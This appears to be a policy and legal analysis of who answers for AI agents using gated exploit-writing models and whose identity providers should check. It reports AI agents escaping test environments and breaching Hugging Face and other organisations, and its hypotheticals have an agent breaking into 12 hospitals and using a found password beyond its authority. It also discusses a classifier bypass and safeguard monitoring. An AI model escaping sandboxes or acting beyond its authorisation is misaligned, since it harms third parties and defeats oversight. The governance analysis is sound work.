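Governments can also penalise a company, and the rules differ on whether it must have known it was breaking them. US sanctions law allows civil penalties under strict liability, without proof of such knowledge, but criminal punishment requires a wilful violation. Carelessness, cooperation and a good compliance programme affect the size of the civil penalty. If the firm's agent sent an analysis to a company on the sanctions list, the firm could face a civil penalty even though no employee had chosen the recipient.

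In export law, a company can be liable for an honest mistake, as under the suspended Affiliates Rule, but some restrictions apply only if it knows about a prohibited use or user. US regulations count awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, and officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

| Basis of responsibility | Who may have to answer | Is fault necessary? |
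|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber terms | The customer | No, but the indemnity applies only to a use that breaks the terms |
| Civil penalties under US sanctions | The company that dealt with a blocked person | No, though fault affects the penalty |
| Export restrictions based on knowledge | The exporter | Yes, and ignoring obvious signs can be enough |
| Negligence | Anyone whose carelessness caused the harm | Yes |

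AI agents make the knowledge test harder to apply. The law normally treats what a human agent learns on the job as known to the principal. Suppose the firm's AI agent reads an email revealing that the recipient of its analysis is a foreign military laboratory, and sends the analysis anyway. If nobody at the firm opens the log until a month later, it is unclear whether the firm "knew". Attributing the agent's knowledge to the firm would treat the program like an employee. Otherwise, the rule would reward firms for never reading their logs, although prosecutors could call that deliberate avoidance.

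### Identifiers and logs

Engineers have proposed several ways to connect an AI agent's action to an accountable party. South and colleagues propose signed delegation tokens that would identify the person granting authority. They also want the system to be auditable, so that everyone involved can verify that nobody has altered the claims and credentials. Ramil and colleagues designed their scheme partly for the case in which an owner denies responsibility for an agent. It would tie the agent's actions to a human and set aside collateral in advance to cover the agent's liabilities.

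Blackburn and colleagues keep two kinds of record. One identifies the agent, its software and the party responsible for it. The other lists who gave the agent authority, for what purpose, within what limits and until when. Separating them is sensible because the agent's permissions can change while its identity stays the same. Nobody may overwrite an entry, so a correction has to be a new entry linked to the old one.

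In a US federal court, a party that relies on a record must first show that it is what the party claims. For computer records, a qualified person can often certify in writing that the system produces accurate results. A useful log for the sixteenth night would need several things:

- The engineer's original instruction, with his name and the time he gave it.
- The contractor's finding and the request that the agent built from it.
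- The model's answer, and every place the agent sent it.
- The versions of the model and of the agent's standing instructions, since an update could change its behaviour.
- The permissions in force at that moment.
- A shared reference number, so that an investigator can match the records of the firm, the platform, the contractor and the provider.

Each log entry can include a hash of the previous one to make tampering visible. If someone deletes the engineer's instruction, the later hashes no longer match. The firm could still recompute the entire chain, so an outsider should regularly receive a copy of the latest hash. These measures don't catch an entry that was wrong from the start, for instance because the engineer used the team lead's login.

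A log can show what the agent received and did, but not why. The agent's written reasons may be useful clues, but they don't always match what influenced its answer. The log also contains the hospital's weaknesses and possibly the exploit, so the firm can't simply give copies to everyone who might later need evidence.

### Two harmless instructions

Suppose the engineer asks the agent to list other hospitals that use the same login software, so that the firm can warn them. Two days later, the team lead tells the agent to confirm every vulnerable server on its list with a working exploit. She means the client's servers, but the agent applies her instruction to the engineer's list and breaks into 12 hospitals that never hired the firm.

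OpenAI bans unauthorised attacks on live systems, so the firm has broken its contract even though both instructions were innocent. The 12 hospitals could sue the firm for negligence, and would probably focus on why it let two people instruct a powerful agent with nothing to stop it leaving the client's network.

Holding either employee personally responsible is harder. Computer-crime laws generally require intent or knowledge, and neither employee knew that the agent would attack another hospital. Under the test for implied authority, a competent human tester would have realised that the team lead wasn't ordering 12 break-ins. A human who carried them out would therefore have exceeded their authority and could be personally liable. When software carries them out, the responsibility has to fall on someone else, and the firm is the obvious candidate.

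A prosecutor might try to combine what the two employees knew. In 1987, a US appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The court accepted that a bank knows the sum of what its employees know, even if no single employee knows all of it. Other courts have been wary of using this idea to prove intent. It wouldn't be enough here anyway, because even together the two employees didn't know how the agent, which alone had both instructions, planned to combine them.

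### Access lent to the contractor

Suppose the firm gives the contractor's agent a token for the gated model so it can verify one finding. The agent also uses the token to write an exploit for a different customer.

Unless OpenAI had consented in writing, the firm broke the cyber terms as soon as it lent the token, so it would probably have to indemnify OpenAI if the other customer's victim sued. The firm could try to recover the money from the contractor, which is a company and can be sued, though perhaps only in a foreign court. Its chances would depend on what their contract says about misuse.

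If the other customer is on the US sanctions list, the firm might also face a penalty, even if it had never heard of that customer. Under the export provisions that require knowledge, investigators would ask whether the firm had ignored warning signs, such as a burst of requests about software that the hospital doesn't use.

The firm could probably prove which requests came from the contractor's agent only if it had given the contractor a separate token instead of a copy of its own. Even if the person who approved lending the token is eligible to use the model, the firm is still responsible for what the contractor did with it.

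### Access that nobody gave

In the third case, the agent finds an old administrator's password in the hospital's files and uses it to enter the network of a neighbouring clinic. Neither the hospital nor the firm authorised this. The clinic had no dealings with either of them, so apparent authority doesn't apply.

Similar events have already happened at AI companies. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's attacked three organisations. The companies were running their own models, with no outside customer requesting access, so no check on who may use the models would have prevented the break-ins. The question these incidents raise is therefore almost entirely one of accountability rather than eligibility.

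Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in September. LASST relies on California's computer-crime law and on the statute that rules out the autonomy defence (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The computer-crime law covers someone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission or causes that access, so LASST has to connect the agents' conduct to somebody's knowledge. It alleges that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or wilful blindness (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

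LASST sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had taken no action. LASST's claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to show an injury of its own. It argues that it was injured because its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing officials and the public about the incident. A court could dismiss the case for lack of such an injury without deciding who answers for the agents.

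California's own lawsuit, filed in November, doesn't need a private victim. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack days later, from Hugging Face. The company also says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company faces.

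The state criticises the decision to test without enough safeguards. That seems a firmer basis for responsibility than proving that an employee knew about a particular break-in. OpenAI's reply that the problem is common may even count against the company, because a common problem is easier to foresee. The same reasoning could apply to customers. After these disclosures, the firm in the running case would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected its agent to use a password it happened to find.

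The European Commission may take a similar approach. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. The Commission has said only that it is assessing their replies to its requests for information. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales under the AI Act. But the Act exempts research activities, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers incidents during testing. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

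An authority also has to learn that something happened. California's law on the most advanced AI models didn't require OpenAI to report the breach, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Much of LASST's account comes from OpenAI's technical report and a report by METR, an independent evaluator. In the running case, the clinic would similarly depend on logs held by the firm it wanted to sue.

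### Legal standing for agents

Some people would close the gap by making AI agents legal persons, able to own money, make contracts and be sued. The clinic could then sue the agent. The law already treats companies as persons, so a supplier can sue a company without working out which shareholder should pay. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a similar status for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be responsible for damage they caused, but the Commission did not take up the idea. Desai and Riedl cite Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, who expect AI with general human abilities soon and argue that the law should treat it as it treats humans.

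However, legal personhood could make it harder to hold the people behind the agent responsible. The firm could give its agent $100 and let it sign the contract with the hospital. If the agent caused $5 million of damage, the hospital could win in court and collect only $100, while the firm kept its fee.

Companies also limit their owners' liability and sometimes go bankrupt, as supporters can point out, but a court can question a company's directors, ban them from running other companies and, in serious cases, imprison them. An agent has no equivalent of a director unless the law names a human. The firm could also copy a bankrupt agent and start again the same day, much more cheaply than it could set up another shell company.

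The law could hold both the firm and the agent liable, which would answer most of this objection. The main practical benefit of legal standing would then be the money the agent held for victims, and governments could secure that by requiring insurance or the kind of collateral that Ramil and colleagues propose. There is a precedent in shipping law, where someone with a claim for damage caused by a ship can often sue the ship itself and have it sold to pay the debt, and the owner may still be liable too.

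## Which identities should have to qualify

Establishing who is liable for an agent's actions doesn't settle who must qualify for access. OpenAI can hold the Delaware firm responsible for everything that happens under its credentials and still have to decide whether the French engineer, the contractor or the majority shareholder must meet the condition for access. A provider could test any of six parties, or it could ignore who is asking and judge only the request.

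To compare the rules at a single gate, suppose the provider offers the exploit-writing model only for legitimate security work and closes it to foreign persons, as the June order defined them. The engineer is on a work visa, and the hospital is American. If the provider looks at a company's owners, it also refuses companies under majority control from a barred country, and it counts the holding company's stake in full.

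### Only the account holder

OpenAI's cyber contract comes close to this rule. A provider could defend it as follows:

1. The account holder has to answer for everything that happens under its credentials.
2. An account holder with money and access to lose will keep ineligible people away from the model.
3. The account holder knows its staff and contractors much better than the provider does.
4. So the provider needs to check only the account holder.

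A penalty deters only account holders who have more to lose than to gain. If a client in the barred country offers $1 million for an exploit, a firm with $200,000 in the bank may take the risk, and a firm founded last month for this purpose has almost nothing to lose.

The provider can reply that it chooses its account holders and can require insurance, professional accreditation or several years in business. Anthropic already asks testing firms for evidence of professional standing. This is a good answer if the gate restricts purpose, but not if it restricts nationality, because a reputable firm can still employ engineers of a restricted nationality.

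### The person who gave the instruction

South and colleagues want a service to be able to verify which human user an agent acts for. They don't discuss whether that user must be eligible for a gated model, but a provider could add the condition:

1. A request gets its purpose from the person who gave the instruction.
2. The gate exists to keep the capability away from people with the wrong purposes or ties.
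3. The agent's credential can name the person who gave the instruction.
4. So that person must qualify.

The claim about purpose is the first problem, because users typically give an agent a goal and leave the choice of operations to it, as Zhou and Zhang point out. On the sixteenth night, the agent itself chose an exploit as the next step, so calling this the engineer's request is somewhat arbitrary. When the agent combined two harmless instructions and broke into 12 hospitals, neither employee had anything like that purpose.

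The firm could solve this by having the agent hold each sensitive request until one designated person, who would have to qualify, confirmed it. The provider would then know whose request it was, whatever had prompted it. However, the team lead could confirm every request the engineer came up with, even if the engineer would not qualify. This is still an improvement if the gate is meant to check purpose, because a second person has read the request, but the government may see it as a loophole if the gate is meant to check nationality.

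### Everyone in the delegation chain

A stricter provider could test every person and organisation that passed authority to the agent:

1. Anyone in the chain can influence what the agent does.
2. One ineligible party is therefore enough to defeat the gate.
3. The provider can check everyone without turning away too many eligible customers.
4. So everyone in the chain must qualify.

Zhou and Zhang's survey gives the argument some support. They explain that a valid permission at one boundary doesn't establish permission at the next, so an agent allowed to read a document may still have no right to send it to anyone. By analogy, a provider shouldn't assume that an approved firm lets only eligible people use its agent.

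The third premise fails quickly as chains get longer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each check wrongly refuses 3% of eligible parties and that a chain needs eight independent checks. The share of fully eligible chains that fail is:

1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 0.22

About 22% of customers who did nothing wrong would lose access. To cut this to 3%, the provider would need each check to wrongly refuse only about 0.4% of eligible parties.

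The errors may not be independent. If one company runs all eight checks and can't read a certain country's new passports, the same people will fail repeatedly. Without independence, the share of chains that fail could range from 3%, if the same chains fail every check, to 24%, if no chain fails more than one.

The benefit doesn't grow with the length of the chain in the same way. If a check misses 10% of ineligible parties, an ineligible contractor has a 10% chance of passing, no matter how many eligible colleagues the provider also checks.

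Extra approvals also take time. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined programmes that give academics access to advanced AI and followed one request through a US university. Besides the AI company's approval, the university required its own review, even for free tools. The request produced a ticket but no substantive answer during the study. One request at one university can't show how common such delays are, but it shows how an eligible researcher can get stuck between two approvals.

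One way to keep the rule is to check fewer people and restrict what the others can do. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) argues that nobody can centrally manage the identities of very large numbers of agents, and proposes relying instead on permissions that narrow at each step. This limits the damage a subagent can do, but a narrow permission from an American doesn't make a foreign contractor eligible.

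A provider could also accept the 22%. Turning away one honest laboratory in five, with a right of appeal, may be reasonable if the model could help someone design a dangerous virus. That rate is harder to justify when the request is to check a hospital's login server.

### Whoever owns or controls the organisation

Anthropic takes this side in its ownership rule. Its reasons amount to roughly this argument:

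1. An owner with control can make a company hand over data or results.
2. A government can put pressure on an owner in its territory.
3. The provider would probably not notice in time.
4. So whoever controls the company must qualify.

The argument bases what the provider should assume on what an owner could do. In the running case, the majority owner takes no part in the job, yet the founders, their staff and the hospital would all lose access to the model because of interference that hasn't happened and may never happen. An owner who does intend to interfere also has good reason to hide their stake by putting it in a cousin's name.

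Anthropic can answer that it can't take an exploit back. If it waits for evidence of interference, it may find that evidence only after the exploit has left the country. This is a strong argument for dangerous capabilities, and it's why a rule about owners' power can be sensible even if most owners never use that power.

The founders could reduce the conflict by limiting the owner's power. The US Defense Department allows some foreign-owned contractors to do classified work if American citizens with security clearances vote the foreign owner's shares. An AI provider could accept a similar arrangement, although it would have to read the agreement and check that the owner followed it.

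### Whoever receives the output

The deemed-export rule already looks at the recipient of technology. A provider could apply the same idea to a model's answers:

1. An exploit is dangerous in the hands of whoever has it, no matter who asked for it.
2. The provider or its customer can control who gets a copy.
3. So the recipients must qualify.

Text is easy to copy, and the provider sees only the first recipient, which here is the firm's agent. It is unclear what counts as the output. The agent receives a working exploit, the team lead may read it in the log, and the hospital gets a report that its login server has a weakness. A rule that counted all three as output would exclude a foreign nurse at the hospital who read the report.

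In practice, providers can respond by restricting the form in which results leave the firm, as Anthropic does for managed services. If the firm also lets only a few US persons access the exploit, the provider can test those few.

The recipient rule was designed for people who receive knowledge, and it fits poorly with software that acts on what it receives. An agent can use an exploit without giving it to anyone. When the agent broke into the 12 hospitals, the damage didn't depend on any human reading the code.

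### The agent itself

Some recent proposals give each agent its own identity. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), every agent has a pair of cryptographic keys and signs its requests, and an organisation rejects anyone without a key before its own agents start work. Without any defence, the organisation stopped an outside attacker with no credentials 20% of the time, because the model refused the request. When it required signatures, it stopped the attacker every time.

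That result concerns attackers who have no key at all. A provider who wanted to admit agents on their own merits would need a more ambitious argument:

1. The provider can recognise the same agent each time it returns.
2. An agent with a good record will probably continue to behave well.
3. People may join or leave during a long run, while the agent stays.
4. So the agent should qualify on its own credential and record.

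An agent's record is a poor guide if the agent can change while its key stays the same. Otsuka and colleagues write that current methods authenticate the container of an identity, such as a token or certificate, but not its content, which includes the model's weights, its instructions and the intent behind its next action. If the engineer gives the agent a malicious instruction, the agent's signature will still be valid.

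*AgentDID* (2026) tries to address this by having one agent check another's current state with a small task. Passing can show that the agent works properly today, but it is much weaker evidence of loyalty, because an agent that meant to misuse an exploit could also pass.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) rely on incentives instead of records. They distinguish "thin" identification, which connects each AI action to a human, from "thick" identification, which picks out AI agents with stable goals of their own. To achieve both, they propose the "A-corp", a new kind of company run by AIs and owned by identifiable humans. An action would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. The AIs in charge would need the company's money and computing power for their own goals, so they would have reason to guard the certificate and avoid lawsuits.

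If this worked, a provider could trust an A-corp much as it trusts a company with a reputation to protect. For now, it is a theory about how AIs would respond to incentives. An A-corp must also have human owners, so the provider would still have to consider who they are.

Other proposals for checking agents also cover who is behind the agent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) sets out five "know your agent" checks, the first of which is to identify the legal person that ultimately stands behind the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists traceable identity as one of ten principles for managing agents, alongside others such as human oversight and giving an agent as little privilege as possible.

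### Judging the request instead

A provider could avoid all these difficulties by asking only what the model is about to do:

1. The harm depends on what the model provides.
2. A filter can separate dangerous requests from harmless ones.
3. Identity checks burden honest users, while dishonest ones can borrow somebody's passport.
4. So access should depend on what is asked, whoever asks it.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that a filter can't do this alone. One of its examples is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher could ask it, and so could someone trying to make a virus harder for the immune system to detect. As with a request for an exploit, the words are the same in both cases, and the user may lie about their job.

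An attacker can also split a harmful project into several such questions that each look ordinary. Wybitul would therefore refuse ambiguous questions by default but answer them for verified users. In biology, an ID check might be enough for moderately risky topics, while the riskiest would require a biosafety certificate.

Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. That is an average over all users, so a virologist would face the check far more often. Wybitul also accepts that linking names to questions creates a risk of surveillance, and that some researchers live in countries that don't issue the necessary certificates.

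Supporters of request rules can respond that a filter doesn't have to be perfect. It can err on the side of refusing, send doubtful requests to a weaker model and check for suspicious patterns across many requests, as Anthropic tried with Fable 5.

### What happened with Fable 5

Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public without asking for anyone's nationality. For protection, it trained the model to decline dangerous requests, used classifiers (smaller AI systems) to block requests that looked harmful, and studied patterns of use afterwards.

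Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" much larger than in any earlier launch. The aim was for a small gap in the classifiers to usually let through only these requests. Anthropic distinguishes such minor bypasses from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them.

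The monitoring depended on keeping data, so Anthropic required that what users sent and received be retained for 30 days, even for business customers whose data was not normally retained. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work.

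Anthropic, the US government and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that none of them had found a universal bypass, but said perfect protection was probably impossible for any provider. The government still responded to a narrow bypass with the June order.

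The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Vetting partners makes clearer sense than excluding foreigners. If one user in a million could find a serious bypass, about 100 of a model's 100 million users could do so, while a group of 2,000 vetted users would probably include no one who could. Vetted security experts are more skilled than the average user, but they also have less need for a bypass.

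The episode is good evidence that a request filter can fail and that a government may not tolerate even a small failure. It doesn't do much to show that a nationality rule works better, because Anthropic couldn't apply the rule to individuals, and a better classifier was part of what persuaded the government to lift it. However, the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

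Anthropic responded by proposing a common scale for the severity of bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. An agreed scale would give a government options between ignoring a bypass and shutting down a model, though companies would have an incentive to score their own failures leniently.

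Fable 5 is also an example of why judging requests doesn't remove the need for identity. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, and that some of it uses stolen credentials. To notice a pattern, Anthropic has to work out which requests belong together. That requires some idea of who is acting, though not proof of legal identity.

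Under the system described there, business customers will be able to keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Automated warnings will go to the customer's staff, and Anthropic's employees won't have to review them. This protects a bank's confidential records. But if the team lead received the warnings, they would pose little threat to her secret client, so the firm should send them to somebody who doesn't direct the agent.

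Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that, as of November 2026, the company still keeps data for 30 days by default for Fable 5 and its successors. Eligible customers can temporarily opt out, but the classifiers continue to check all their traffic.

### The sixteenth night under each rule

In the table, a party is "wrongly shut out" if it has a legitimate purpose and loses access even though nothing suggests it would misuse the model. The secret client is the one from the barred country whom the team lead might be serving privately.

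| Who or what must qualify | Request for the exploit | Who is missed | Who is wrongly shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account holder | Admitted | The engineer, the barred owner, the contractor and any secret client | Nobody in this case |
| Instructing person | Refused, because the engineer gave the instruction | The barred owner, the contractor and any secret client | The engineer, and the hospital that needs the test |
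| Everyone in the delegation chain | Refused, because the engineer is in it | The barred owner and the contractor, who granted no authority for this request, and any secret client | The engineer, the team lead and the hospital |
| Owners | Refused at 55% | The engineer, the contractor and any secret client | The founders, the staff and the hospital, if the owner never interferes |
| Recipient of the output | Admitted if only US persons can open the exploit | The engineer as instructor, the barred owner and any secret client | Foreign staff who need the result for their work |
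| The agent | Admitted if its record is clean | Everyone behind the agent | Honest firms whose agents are too new to have a record |
| The request alone | Refused under safeguards like Fable 5's | Attackers who split their work into ordinary-looking requests | The firm and the hospital |

The whole-chain rule doesn't cover the contractor because its agent supplied information but no authority. If the provider wanted to include everyone who influenced a request, it would have to check everyone who wrote a document that the requesting agent had read.

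No rule about identity catches the secret client, because nobody declares it. Monitoring the requests gives a better chance.

### Combining the rules

Several proposals consider both the request and the user's identity. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests offering a powerful model broadly and checking a user's permission only when they try to use a dual-use capability, one that could serve both good and harmful ends. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which argues for giving cyber defenders better access than attackers, points out that controls aimed only at cyber abilities are less likely to make the rest of the model worse, although some of these controls still need research.

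Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that the company sends flagged questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models, and that teams whose legitimate work suffers can apply for verification to avoid this. Most people never have to identify themselves for this purpose.

For agents, a provider could build on this with three further requirements:

- Every request carries the name of an accountable party.
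- The checks become stricter as the capability becomes more dangerous.
- The provider checks ownership only when access or dangerous output passes from one organisation to another.

The accountable party should be an organisation that can pay for damage, together with a person there who can stop the agent. Arbel and colleagues say that connecting AI actions to humans is like the know-your-customer rules in finance. The purpose is to find someone to hold responsible, and the named person wouldn't have to write each request. This is a modest demand, but Lavinda found that five to seven of the ten academic programmes in the study didn't say who was liable.

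*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) makes the most detailed case for graduated checks and proposes three tiers. Anyone could use the least capable systems anonymously, researchers and businesses would register for the middle tier, and only vetted organisations could use the most powerful systems. Every use in the top tier would be traceable to an accountable party.

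They rate a system on four measures: its capability, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences could be in its field, and its intended use and safety record. They then assign it to the highest tier that any of these indicates. A system that works for long periods with delegated authority, or that starts subagents, moves towards the top tier even if its capability alone would put it lower. The firm's agent does both. A provider that followed this approach might let an employee ask a model about a software flaw in a chat but require a stricter check before the same model ran unattended for three weeks.

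Toh and Jain want regulators or an international standards body to set the tiers, because companies that classify their own systems lack independent verification. At present providers mostly set the tiers themselves, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for their cyber programmes.

Checking ownership only at the boundaries between organisations is an extrapolation from correspondent banking. The provider would check the firm's owners when the firm applied and again whenever it was sold. The firm would check the contractor's owners before sending it an exploit, but not before receiving a finding from it. Inside the firm, nobody would repeat the check when the team lead passed work to the engineer or the agent started another process.

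This would reduce the number of checks. If the provider checked only the firm's purpose, its owners and the named person, and each check wrongly refused 3% of eligible parties, about 9% of eligible customers would fail instead of 22%.

In the running case, the provider would still refuse the firm because of the 55% stake, but would admit it if the founders bought out the other shareholders. The agent would then ask the named person to approve the exploit, and the test would wait until morning. The engineer could still instruct the agent, but he couldn't approve the exploit or open it. That satisfies the concern behind export law that a foreign person might receive controlled technology. A government that objected to his influence over the agent would have to ban him from instructing it, and the firm would have to enforce the ban.

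The combination has its own weaknesses. The named person may approve everything without reading it. Random reviews might help with this. For example, a reviewer could pick one approved exploit a month and ask the named person what it was for. A firm could also divide an attack into steps that each fall below the threshold for a stricter check. Monitoring across requests helps with this if the provider can connect the accounts that the steps come from.

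Small organisations would find even these checks difficult. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that OpenAI's initiative gives priority to defenders with few resources, such as local governments, community banks and the people who protect water systems. Many of them probably have no security team to vet. They could hire an approved firm, as the hospital does, and get the finished work without qualifying themselves. Rejecting a firm could then also leave its clients without help, so the provider should give the firm its reasons and a quick appeal.
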